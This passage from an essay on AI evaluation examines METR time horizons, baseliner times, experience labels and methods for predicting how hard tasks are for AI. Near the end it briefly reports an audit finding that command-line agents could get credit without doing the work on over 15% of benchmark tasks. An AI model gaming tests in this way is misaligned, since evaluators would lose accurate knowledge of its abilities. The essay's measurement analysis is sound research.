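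| Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by moving calculations to a graphics chip | 8 hours |

Each AI agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in this form:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(t)

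Here t is the human time. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when success and failure are equally likely. Since log2(t) rises by one whenever t doubles, each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by b. The method resembles item response theory, except that it uses human time as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the results.

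Suppose that a model's curve has a = 4 and b = 0.8, with times in minutes. At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so log2(t) = 4 / 0.8 = 5, and t is 2^5, or 32 minutes. At the 80% horizon success is four times as likely as failure, which makes the log-odds ln(4), or 1.39. Then log2(t) = (4 − 1.39) / 0.8 = 3.27, and t is about 10 minutes. The same curve gives a prediction for any other length:

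| Task length | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 50% |
| 64 minutes | 31% |
| 256 minutes | 8% |

The models in the 2025 paper had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so b was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Their success rates therefore fell more gradually than in this example.

These percentages are averages over many tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be only roughly true.

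The next table combines results from Kwa and colleagues, Nguyen and Fithian, METR, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | |
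| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later data give a shorter doubling time, which *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts at about four months. The analysis also found that four reasonable growth models fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

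The last interval in the table is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough for Opus 4.6. Only 19 were longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time. A few tasks can therefore change the result considerably. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

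### Whose time the label measures

The choice of baseliners affects every label, and faster baseliners produce a shorter horizon. If METR had used engineers who did everything twice as fast, each log2(t) would be lower by one. The curve in the example would become 3.2 − 0.8 × log2(t), and the 50% horizon would be 16 minutes instead of 32, although the model would be just as capable. One of the paper's main authors writes, in a note for METR on the limits of the method, that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners.

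Familiarity with the project can matter even more than general skill. In a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code. A repair that takes a contractor three hours would therefore take a maintainer 10 to 36 minutes. The AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

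METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, which fits the evidence that experience loses much of its value when people change employers. If the ratio from METR's repairs holds at a given company, an agent with a three-hour horizon will fail half the time on jobs that the company's own staff finish in 10 to 36 minutes.

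METR based its labels on the times of contractors who, like the agent, had to read an unfamiliar codebase before working on it. Maintainers' times would have been unfair to the agent because maintainers already know the code. However, professionals already have context for most of their work, so the low-context labels compare the agent with a professional in an unusual situation.

### Averages and failed attempts

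When several people finish the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the arithmetic mean does. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the arithmetic mean is 5. Using the arithmetic mean would increase METR's task times by about 25% on average.

Now suppose that a third baseliner works on the task for 10 hours and fails. METR would ignore this attempt and keep the label at 4 hours, but the attempt may be evidence that the task takes longer. If the third baseliner would have finished just after 10 hours, the geometric mean of all three times would be 5.4 hours. If they would have needed 40 hours, it would be 8.6 hours. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can make use of such incomplete times.

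METR left out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Someone who gives up because they can't install the software, for example, has shown little about how long the work takes. On the two sets of longer tasks in the 2025 paper, baseliners succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so METR dropped almost half of the attempts.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalysed the data to include the failures and the uncertainty in human times. Counting failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn a 12-hour horizon into 15 to 18 hours. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

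The doubling time is stable because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every label is half as long as it should be, a model with a reported horizon of 1 hour actually has a horizon of 2 hours, and a later model with a reported horizon of 8 hours actually has one of 16. The horizon doubles three times in either case. METR's method is therefore much better for measuring the pace of progress than for estimating what length of task a particular model can handle.

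Unlike the failures, random errors in the labels make the horizons of the strongest models too long. METR's post on modelling assumptions explains that the longest tasks in a set of noisy measurements are likely to have overestimated times, because tasks that people happened to do slowly end up at the top. The post estimates that correcting for this would reduce the horizons by around 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is plausible. If this estimate and ErnestScribbler's are both about right, the two corrections roughly cancel out. However, they come from separate analyses, so this is not a reason to trust the original figures to the nearest hour.

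METR may have had its stronger baseliners do the harder tasks, which would make its estimate of the doubling time too long. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Suppose that models advanced from a 1-hour to an 8-hour horizon in 12 months, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If typical baseliners would have needed 16 hours for the 8-hour tasks, the models really went through four doublings, or one every three months. An evaluator could check for this error by giving the same baseliners both easy and hard tasks.

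### The baseliners' own horizon

The same calculation works for people. An analyst can fit a curve to the baseliners' successes and failures and find the task length at which half of their attempts succeed. For METR's baseliners, this gives a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours.

The 1.5-hour figure reflects how often people succeeded under METR's conditions, where they worked alone on an unfamiliar problem. At work, software engineers regularly finish projects that take weeks, and when they get stuck they can ask a colleague or come back to the problem the next day. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5, with its horizon of over two hours, had overtaken professionals with five years' experience.

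*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed 50% success standard is arbitrary because people fall below it on long tasks. If people succeed at 30% of eight-hour tasks and a model succeeds at 35%, the model outperforms people but still misses the standard. The post proposes a horizon based on human reliability, defined as the longest task length at which the model still succeeds more often than the people tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

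METR has given little weight to its baseliners' success rates, mainly because the baseliners didn't have strong enough incentives to keep going on long tasks and some of them worked outside their expertise. Both are good reasons not to treat 1.5 hours as the limit of what professionals can do. The second is also a reason to doubt the time labels, because a baseliner with the wrong specialism who eventually succeeds will probably have taken longer than a suitable expert would.

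The proposed measure has a mathematical problem as well. It depends on where two curves cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a small change can move the crossing point enormously. Suppose that people's log-odds of success are 3.25 − 0.5 × log2(t), which gives them a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, and compare two models that both have a = 5:

| Model's b | 50% horizon | Length up to which the model beats people |
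| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.65 | 3.4 hours | 54 hours |
| 0.60 | 5.4 hours | 3,089 hours |

The second model is somewhat better, but its horizon relative to people is 57 times as long. At 3,089 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work, it is also far longer than any task METR's baseliners attempted. The general idea is still sound, and an evaluator can avoid this problem by directly comparing success rates at task lengths where both people and models have attempted enough tasks.

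### Times that nobody measured

As models improve, evaluators need longer tasks, which are expensive to time. If four people attempt a 30-hour task, the evaluator pays for up to three weeks of skilled work to label one task. Evaluators therefore rely increasingly on estimates. In the 2025 paper, 21 of 169 tasks had no human baseline. In the later suite of 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% had an expert's estimate in place of a measured time. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that long tasks are more likely than short ones to have guessed times.

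METR checked its estimates on tasks that also had successful baselines. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the inferred true length. Single timed attempts were only somewhat more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about three, because people differ so much in speed. An evaluator can improve a measurement by timing more people, but asking for more estimates may only repeat a shared mistake.

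METR's November 2026 results depend partly on tasks of this kind. In May, METR had warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) then presented evaluations of public models on a larger suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the additions include tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some open-ended tasks that require judgement. It also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

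If estimates for the new tasks are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, the true length of a task labelled 40 hours is probably between 10 and 160 hours. A model's horizon is less uncertain because it is based on many tasks, whose random errors partly cancel out. A general tendency to overestimate long tasks would not cancel out. It would make the newest models' horizons too long without affecting the older ones, so progress would look faster than it was. The note for METR raises the same concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

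SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of repairs to open-source software. Annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues used these estimates as labels, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on METR's own tasks. Relative to the time METR's contractors needed, the annotators had underestimated the easiest repairs more than the others. A weaker model's horizon depends mostly on easy tasks, so this lowered the starting point of the trend and made growth look faster. For example, a rise in a model's true horizon from 15 minutes to an hour is two doublings, but it looks like 3.6 if the 15-minute tasks are labelled as 5 minutes and the hour-long tasks are labelled correctly.

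Some researchers ask language models to estimate the times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* had them estimate how long a median AI researcher, working without AI assistance, would need for each task in a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The resulting horizons followed a single curve very closely. This is some evidence that the estimates put the tasks in a sensible order, but the curve could be equally smooth if every estimate were three times too long. METR also let people use language models on some tasks, which would make them faster, so its horizons would be shorter than WeirdML's for the same model.

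AISI also publishes time horizons for its narrow cyber tasks, and its trends report put their doubling time at roughly eight months. Most task times are estimates, but the doubling time may still be about right if the estimates are equally accurate for short and long tasks. The horizon lengths themselves are harder to trust, especially for recent models. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and the strongest models now reliably solve even the longest tasks. A curve fitted to their results therefore doesn't fall to a 50% success rate within the suite's range, so the horizon depends on how the analyst extends the curve.

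### Hours of work and years of experience

The 12-hour limit may seem to conflict with AISI's claim that some of the same tasks typically require over ten years of experience. There is no contradiction, because a time label measures how long someone needs to use a skill, and an experience label measures how long they needed to acquire it. The two can differ in either direction, as these invented examples from a company's security team illustrate:

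| Task | Time label | Experience needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reset an employee's password | 5 minutes | A day's training |
| Recognise from a few odd log entries that an intruder is in the network | 10 minutes | Probably years |
| Check 2,000 accounts by hand against a list of people who have left | 30 hours | A day's training |
| Find an unknown flaw in a compiled program | 30 hours | Probably years |

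METR's tasks show some of the same mismatch. Fixing the molecular simulation takes 9 minutes but may baffle anyone who hasn't used such software, while writing the data converter takes 56 minutes but is ordinary work for a junior programmer. METR does exclude the most obvious cases of long but easy work. For example, it doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

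The longer a task is, the harder it is to ensure that it isn't just a collection of shorter ones. Cotra argues that most software projects that take a team many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A model that can do the parts and keep good records might complete the whole project, even though no part is harder than what the model could do before. She mentions a colleague's suggestion to label tasks instead by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, a task that takes one person months is still long if a hundred people couldn't finish it any faster.

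The success filter, which counts only successful attempts, further weakens the link between time and expertise. Suppose that ten professionals attempt two tasks. All ten finish the first in about two hours, but only one finishes the second, also in two hours. Both tasks are labelled as two hours, although the second is much closer to what people mean by an expert-level task. Evaluators could show this difference by publishing the share of baseliners who succeeded alongside each time label. METR has already recorded these successes and failures, but it would need better-matched and better-motivated baseliners before the failures could show that a task requires rare skill.

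## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI

People call a task hard for at least three different reasons. It may take a long time to learn, it may take a long time to do once learned, or trained people may often get it wrong. Years of experience measure the cost of learning and hours measure the cost of doing. To measure the chance of error, an evaluator has to count successes and failures. The table gives rough judgements for some familiar tasks:

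| Task | Time to learn | Time to do | Chance that a trained person fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land an airliner in calm weather | Years | Minutes | Tiny |
| Spot an early tumour on a scan | Years | Minutes | Considerable |
| Copy 3,000 handwritten addresses without a mistake | An hour | About a week | Very high |
| Paint a long fence | An hour | Days | Low |
| Predict whether a share price will rise tomorrow | Training hardly helps | Minutes | About half |

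Copying an address is easy, but a clerk who gets one in a thousand wrong has about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of copying 3,000 correctly.

An AI system's success rate on a task measures only how likely it is to fail. Labeling tasks by the years of experience or hours of work that people need is therefore useful for judging AI only if those numbers also predict how often AI systems fail.

### Would long training make a task hard for a model?

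One argument for experience labels is that long training usually has a reason. A profession may need ten years because important cases are rare, because many details interact, or because much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it into words. Each of these could also make the work hard for a model. Rare cases are also rare in its training data, and tacit knowledge, such as the unwritten warning signs nurses use to recognise infections in premature babies, is mostly missing from it. If this argument is right, then of two tasks that take people equally long, AI systems should fail more often at the one that needs more experience.

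The opposing argument is that many of those years reflect how slowly people learn. A law student spends years reading, forgets much of it, and would have to start again to become an accountant. A language model learns in a single training process from most of what lawyers and accountants have written. If so, the years of experience a person needs for a task should predict little about whether AI can do it, wherever the knowledge is in print.

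Tasks that people can do without training can also be hard for machines. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at board games far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He suggested that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and underestimate how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and people find it hard.

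| Task | Prediction if long training means difficulty | Prediction if written knowledge removes the cost | Prediction from Moravec's paradox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer a question from a law exam | Hard for AI | Easy for AI | Easy for AI |
| Notice that a premature baby looks unwell | Hard for AI | Hard, if the signs aren't in print | Hard for AI |
| Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Easy for AI | No clear prediction | Hard for AI |

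According to the note for METR on the limits of time horizons, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. This supports Moravec's observation that tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines.

A task that takes ten years of mostly practice to learn seems more likely to be too hard for a model than one that takes ten years of mostly reading, though both would get the same experience label. A model has access to much of what people learn from books but lacks much of what they learn from working with patients, clients or machinery.

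People who write tests for AI agents find that some tasks are hard for people but easy for AI, and others are the reverse. Terminal-Bench tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Bercovich (2026), one of its reviewers, notes in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days but little training. In one test, though, GPT-5 opened a simple text editor and got stuck because it could not operate the program, which a person could use quickly without training.

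### How well hours predict AI success

The hours a task takes a person are more directly linked to AI failure than the years of experience it requires. A long task often consists of steps that depend on each other, so one bad step can ruin the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing ten such steps in a row and a 37% chance of completing 100.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's software tasks. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds equal difficulty, and used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate the shape of the relationship. Their main model has two parts:

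log-odds of success = ability − β × difficulty

difficulty = f(log2(t)) + family effect + task effect

Here t is the human time, each AI system has its own ability, and β is the same for all of them. The function f is a flexible curve that never falls. METR's tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and the family effect covers what the tasks in a family have in common. The task effect covers whatever else makes a task harder or easier than others of the same length.

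The model also accounts for an AI system's tendency to get the same result each time it attempts a task. If the attempts were independent, a METR-style curve would predict that all of a system's attempts at a task agree about 60% of the time. In the data, they agreed 83% of the time.

The curve f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's 25-minute tasks were therefore barely harder for AI systems than its 3-minute ones, although people took eight times as long over them. The new model predicted AI success on unseen families of tasks better than METR-style curves did. Most of the improvement was for systems whose horizons METR had put between 2 and 15 minutes. The flat stretch may just reflect the particular tasks METR wrote, but it shows that a task's time label can be very informative about its difficulty for AI over a wide range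 and almost useless within part of that range.

The time a task takes people is a much weaker guide to AI success on the written work in "Rising Tides", where workers rated AI answers to examples of tasks from their own occupations. Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds of success were only 0.27 lower for a task ten times as long, compared with 1.08 lower when they reanalysed METR's data. If the success rate starts at 60%, it would fall to 53% in "Rising Tides" and to 34% in METR's data. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks reduced the 1.08 only to 0.99, so the gap isn't just due to very short tasks that AI systems nearly always complete.

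Mertens and colleagues explain the difference by how the number of dependent steps grows with time:

number of dependent steps = constant × time^γ

A task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps if γ is 1, but fewer than twice as many if γ is 0.25. Ten hours of debugging may be a single chain in which every step depends on the one before it, while ten hours of writing a training manual may produce twenty sections that hardly depend on each other.

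The workers' ratings may also explain part of the difference. If workers overlooked more mistakes in longer tasks, which are often harder to check, AI success would seem to fall less with task length than it really did. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would also make the decline look smaller, though Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

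On-screen tasks that are quick for people are often hard for AI. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), built by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 office and everyday computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by finding the right amount among messy receipts, looking up employee details in an old report, and responding to an email that arrives halfway through. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

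The researchers sorted the tasks by how long they take people and compared this with how agents did:

| Difficulty for people | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
| --- | --- |
| Hard | 76.3% |
| Medium | 57.4% |
| Easy | 44.4% |

Human difficulty helps predict which tasks are hard for agents here, since the odds that a task is hard for agents are four times as high in the top row as in the bottom row. But if we pick one human-hard task and one human-easy task at random, there is a 42% chance that only the human-hard task will be hard for agents, and an 11% chance that only the human-easy task will be. In the remaining 47% of cases, both or neither will be hard for agents.

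Agents failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user, and only rarely because they couldn't click the right button. The screen could also change between when an agent looked at it and when it acted. People handle such things without thinking of them as part of the job, so they add little to a task's time label.

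Comparisons across fields show much larger mismatches. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, it found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on visual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos.

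METR's note reports that price also did not correlate with whether a model succeeded on the jobs in SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming work. This is surprising because expensive jobs should usually take longer, and the note's author doesn't know the reason. One possible reason is that prices also reflect how urgent a job is or how few freelancers want it, so this result is weaker evidence against time labels than a lack of correlation with hours would be.

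The hours a task takes a person are a fairly good guide to which of two software tasks is harder for AI, but a poor way to compare a software task with one that depends on sight. The choice of tasks may also make the link between human time and difficulty for AI look stronger than it is. According to Bercovich, the rules for the third version of Terminal-Bench exclude anything that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days. Such a rule leaves hardly any tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

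### Years, schooling and assigned labels

No published study appears to have tested whether the years of experience a task requires predict AI success among tasks that take people equally long. The models AISI tested do worse on tasks in its higher experience tiers, but those tasks probably also take longer, so the results can't separate the effect of experience from that of task length.

The best available substitute is to compare occupations. Mertens and colleagues don't report results by required experience or education, but they do report success rates and average task times for 22 groups of occupations. These examples have roughly similar times within each half of the table:

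| Group of occupations | Average human time | Usable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% |
| Community and social service | 11.2 hours | 61.5% |
| Construction and extraction | 12.1 hours | 68.4% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 3.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Production | 3.3 hours | 67.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 63.9% |

The results are mixed on whether long training predicts difficulty. The top half suggests that it does, since lawyers usually train for much longer than construction workers. But in the bottom half, the models did equally well on the tasks of office assistants and those of doctors and nurses, who train for much longer. The comparison is rough because the study included only tasks that a model could complete in writing, so the construction tasks were probably things like reports and estimates. Lawyers may also be stricter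 about what they would accept without edits.

Something about occupations besides task time also seems to matter. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope for time fell from 0.24 to 0.17, so almost a third of the apparent effect of time came from differences between occupations. Occupations with long tasks may need more training, but they may also differ in many other ways, such as how precise an acceptable answer has to be.

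Some direct comparisons of agents and workers suggest instead that agents do better at work that needs more expertise. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents did only mediocre work on administrative tasks and other routine computer work, which need less specialised expertise. They seemed more capable in expert fields such as engineering, and came closest to human quality in writing and data analysis. The quality of the 2025 agents' work is out of date, but the pattern fits later results from OSWORLD 2.0. Office assistants may need little training because almost everybody can already read a messy form and notice when a program has not saved it.

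Labels that researchers assign from their own judgement can be wrong in both directions. Frigo, Saladino and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*, tested ten language models on ten kinds of question about computer networks, and labelled each question easy, medium or hard by the reasoning they thought it required. The results include these examples:

| Question | Researchers' label | Correct answers |
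| --- | --- | --- |
| Which devices have the most network addresses? | Easy | 10% for Llama 3.1, 20% for RNJ-1 |
| Does any name server let others copy its records, and who can copy them? | Hard | 98% to 100% for capable models |
| What are all the distinct subnetworks? | Hard | 80% for Kimi K2.5, under 20% for most of the small models |

Network size was also a poor guide to difficulty. The best small model, Ministral 3, never listed the subnetworks correctly for the simplest or the most complex network, but succeeded on three in between. Frigo and colleagues conclude that the specific reasoning operation matters more than the label. The models had trouble finding the shortest list that covers everything but could easily look up a security setting, even though a person might need training to know where to look.

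This test shows that experts' impressions of difficulty can be a bad predictor of difficulty for AI. That is a serious problem for experience labels, which are usually based on such impressions. The test doesn't show that the questions' actual difficulty for people was a bad predictor, because no people took it.

### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

If the specific operations in a task matter most, an evaluator could try to predict from them how hard the task is for AI. Two studies from August 2026 did this without using how long tasks take people or how many years of experience they require.

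Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed 45,769 software repairs that one AI agent had attempted, usually several times each. They measured 54 features of the correct repair, the codebase and the written instructions. They then used a statistical model to predict from these features which repairs the agent could make. In comparisons between a repair the agent made and one it didn't, the model scored the successful repair higher 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This percentage is called the AUC.

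The most useful features were how scattered the repair was and how large the codebase was. Changing ten lines in one place was easier than changing one line in each of ten places. The wording of the instructions mattered mainly for repairs of moderate difficulty. Scattered repairs and large codebases plausibly make the work harder because an agent has to find every place that needs changing and keep the changes consistent. They would probably slow a person down too, which may partly explain why time labels work in software.

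An evaluator can measure how scattered a repair is only after someone has made it, so this method can't rate unsolved problems. Repairs from the same codebase could also appear in both the model's training data and its test data, so the model may have partly learned which codebases were easy for this agent.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) covers a much wider range of work, with 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and results from 497 agents. It predicts difficulty using only information available before any agent attempts a task. The most useful single type of information was entropy, here meaning how uncertain a small language model is about each next word in a discussion of how to solve the task.

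The best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the tasks' actual difficulty for AI, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For benchmarks entirely new to the predictor, the correlation was 0.23. If difficulty follows a bell curve, the method puts about 64% of pairs of tasks in the right order on familiar benchmarks and 58% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for choosing which draft tasks to test first, but far too inaccurate to serve as a difficulty label.

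Krsteski and Meyer also show that poor predictions can have a high AUC. When they gave every task the same difficulty, they still got an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although all tasks within a benchmark still had the same difficulty. Al-Haque and Johnson tested a single agent, so differences between agents can't have inflated their result, but differences between codebases could have.

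It isn't clear, then, that task features predict AI difficulty better than human time does. Nobody seems to have compared them on the same tasks, and a fair comparison would need a set of tasks with a realistic spread of lengths. Unlike human time, the features can explain why a task is hard and so suggest what to change to make another one harder.

These methods can predict difficulty only as the test measured it. Krsteski and Meyer found that some unexpectedly hard tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. Other tasks can look easier than they are because an agent can cheat. According to Bercovich, an audit of five benchmarks for command-line agents found that agents could get credit without doing the work on over 15% of the tasks.

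### Inferring human time from AI results

Some researchers have used AI results to estimate how long tasks take people. This would save a lot of money, because testing forty models on a task usually costs much less than paying several professionals to do it.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, first use item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which models succeed. They then take METR's 170 original tasks, for which human times are known, and fit a straight line:

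log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

In a linear fit, difficulty for AI accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26. The fitted line gives an estimate of the human time for a task from another benchmark, based on that task's difficulty.

The method works only if AI difficulty is related to human time in the new tasks as it is in METR's software tasks. Suppose a difficulty of 0 corresponds to ten minutes. If dismissing an unusual pop-up takes a person ten seconds but has a difficulty of 5 because most models fail, BRIDGE would estimate the human time as 10 × 2.26^5 minutes, or almost ten hours. A mismatch of the kind that OSWORLD 2.0 found would therefore look like a long task.

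The theoretical argument for the straight line has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues assume that the best models' ability scores rise steadily over time. They combine this with METR's finding that time horizons grow exponentially, and conclude that ability must rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. But METR's finding already depends on using human time to measure how hard tasks are for AI. Similarly, BRIDGE's estimate that horizons double about every six months does not independently confirm METR's trend, because BRIDGE uses METR's tasks to set its scale.

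The method has passed some tests within software and hacking. On Cybench, 92.3% of its estimates were between half and twice the time the fastest human team took, although Liu and colleagues left out challenges that no model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, its estimates matched the annotators' time bands better than those of two language models that read the tasks. BRIDGE therefore seems useful for filling in missing times in fields where somebody has checked that human time predicts AI difficulty. It can't be used to test whether that relationship holds in a new field, because it assumes the relationship.

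### The right order and equal steps

A difficulty scale can put tasks in the right order without having equal steps between them, just as the finishing order of a race shows who was faster but not by how much. Evaluators need only the right order to tell which of two models is better, but to show that progress is speeding up, they also need the steps to be the same size across the scale.

Nguyen and Fithian call these properties predictiveness and comparability. The flat stretch in METR's tasks, between 2 and 30 minutes, is a problem for both. A longer time there hardly predicts greater difficulty, and a tenfold rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

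Researchers disagree about what should count as equal steps in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, which seems absurd for one new version of a model. Measured in doublings, Opus 4.6 added about 1.3, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. METR's measurements fit both descriptions equally well.

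Ability scores from item response theory offer one way to avoid the choice, because they don't depend on a conversion to human time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated such scores and found that, after rescaling, the scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. This supports counting doublings rather than hours. They suggest that METR's method may in effect estimate this kind of general ability on its tasks, even where it gets the horizon wrong.

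Ability scores have equal steps only in the sense that each step multiplies a model's odds of success on any task by the same factor. This follows from the formula researchers chose. Another formula might fit the data about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but it would change the distances between them.

Equal steps in the odds may not be equally useful either. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds of success by 11, as does raising it from 1% to 10%. A bank that wants to automate payments would care far more about the first improvement, while a laboratory that can cheaply test every suggestion for a new drug might care more about the second. Perhaps no single scale of capability suits both, so anyone making a claim about the speed of progress should specify what its steps measure.

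### A test of years against hours

Evaluators could find out whether experience labels add anything to time labels without running new AI tests. METR's 228 tasks already have human times and results from 26 AI systems. Five professionals could read each task and estimate how many years of study and of practice a person would need to have an even chance of success. At 15 minutes per task for each rater, this would take 285 hours in total. The raters shouldn't see the human times or the AI results, which could influence their estimates.

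An analyst could then add years to Nguyen and Fithian's equation:

difficulty = f(log2(t)) + c × log2(1 + years) + family effect + task effect

If c is above zero, tasks that need more experience are harder for AI than other tasks of the same length. If c is close to zero, the experience label adds no information beyond the time label. If c is below zero, AI systems do relatively better at work that needs long training, as one might expect from Moravec's paradox. The analyst should also check whether including years improves predictions for task families not used to fit the equation. Replacing total years with separate terms for study and practice would test whether written knowledge explains any difference.

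METR's tasks may not be enough, because those that need more years probably also take more hours. If the two have a correlation of 0.8, the 228 tasks provide only as much information about c as 82 tasks in which years and hours were unrelated. A better test would include tasks with every combination of the two. In accounting, for example, it might include:

| | Short task | Long task |
| --- | --- | --- |
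| Little training | Match 50 receipts to a bank statement | Match 5,000 receipts to bank statements |
| Long training | Spot signs of fraud in a one-page set of accounts | Work out the tax consequences of merging two multinational companies |

People would also have to attempt the tasks, since the raters' estimates of experience could be wrong. Among tasks of equal length, about 85 would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between years of experience and difficulty for AI. If five people at each of four levels of experience attempted every task, and the average attempt took five hours, the study would need 8,500 hours, or about five years of full-time work. That much work would be expensive for a university, but the cost is small compared with what AI companies spend on testing.

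Unreliable experience ratings could hide a real effect of experience, and unreliable human times could make experience seem to matter when it is only a second, indirect measure of how long the tasks take. The study would therefore need several timed attempts and several independent experience ratings for every task.

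## Which people an AI's score is compared with

An evaluator who doesn't trust difficulty labels can give people and AI systems the same tasks and compare their scores. The result depends on which people take the test and which statistic represents them. The reference group could be the general public, graduates in the subject, working professionals, or specialists in the exact subfield. The statistic could be the group's average score, median (the middle score), or best individual score, or the score of a team that pools its answers.

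Suppose that an AI scores 60% on an invented test about plant diseases. Five people from each group take the test alone, and then each group answers it again as a team:

| Reference group | Individual scores (%) | Average | Median | Best | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General public | 6, 10, 12, 17, 25 | 14 | 12 | 25 | 16 |
| Biology graduates | 20, 26, 30, 36, 48 | 32 | 30 | 48 | 45 |
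| Plant-disease professionals | 38, 42, 48, 54, 68 | 50 | 48 | 68 | 72 |
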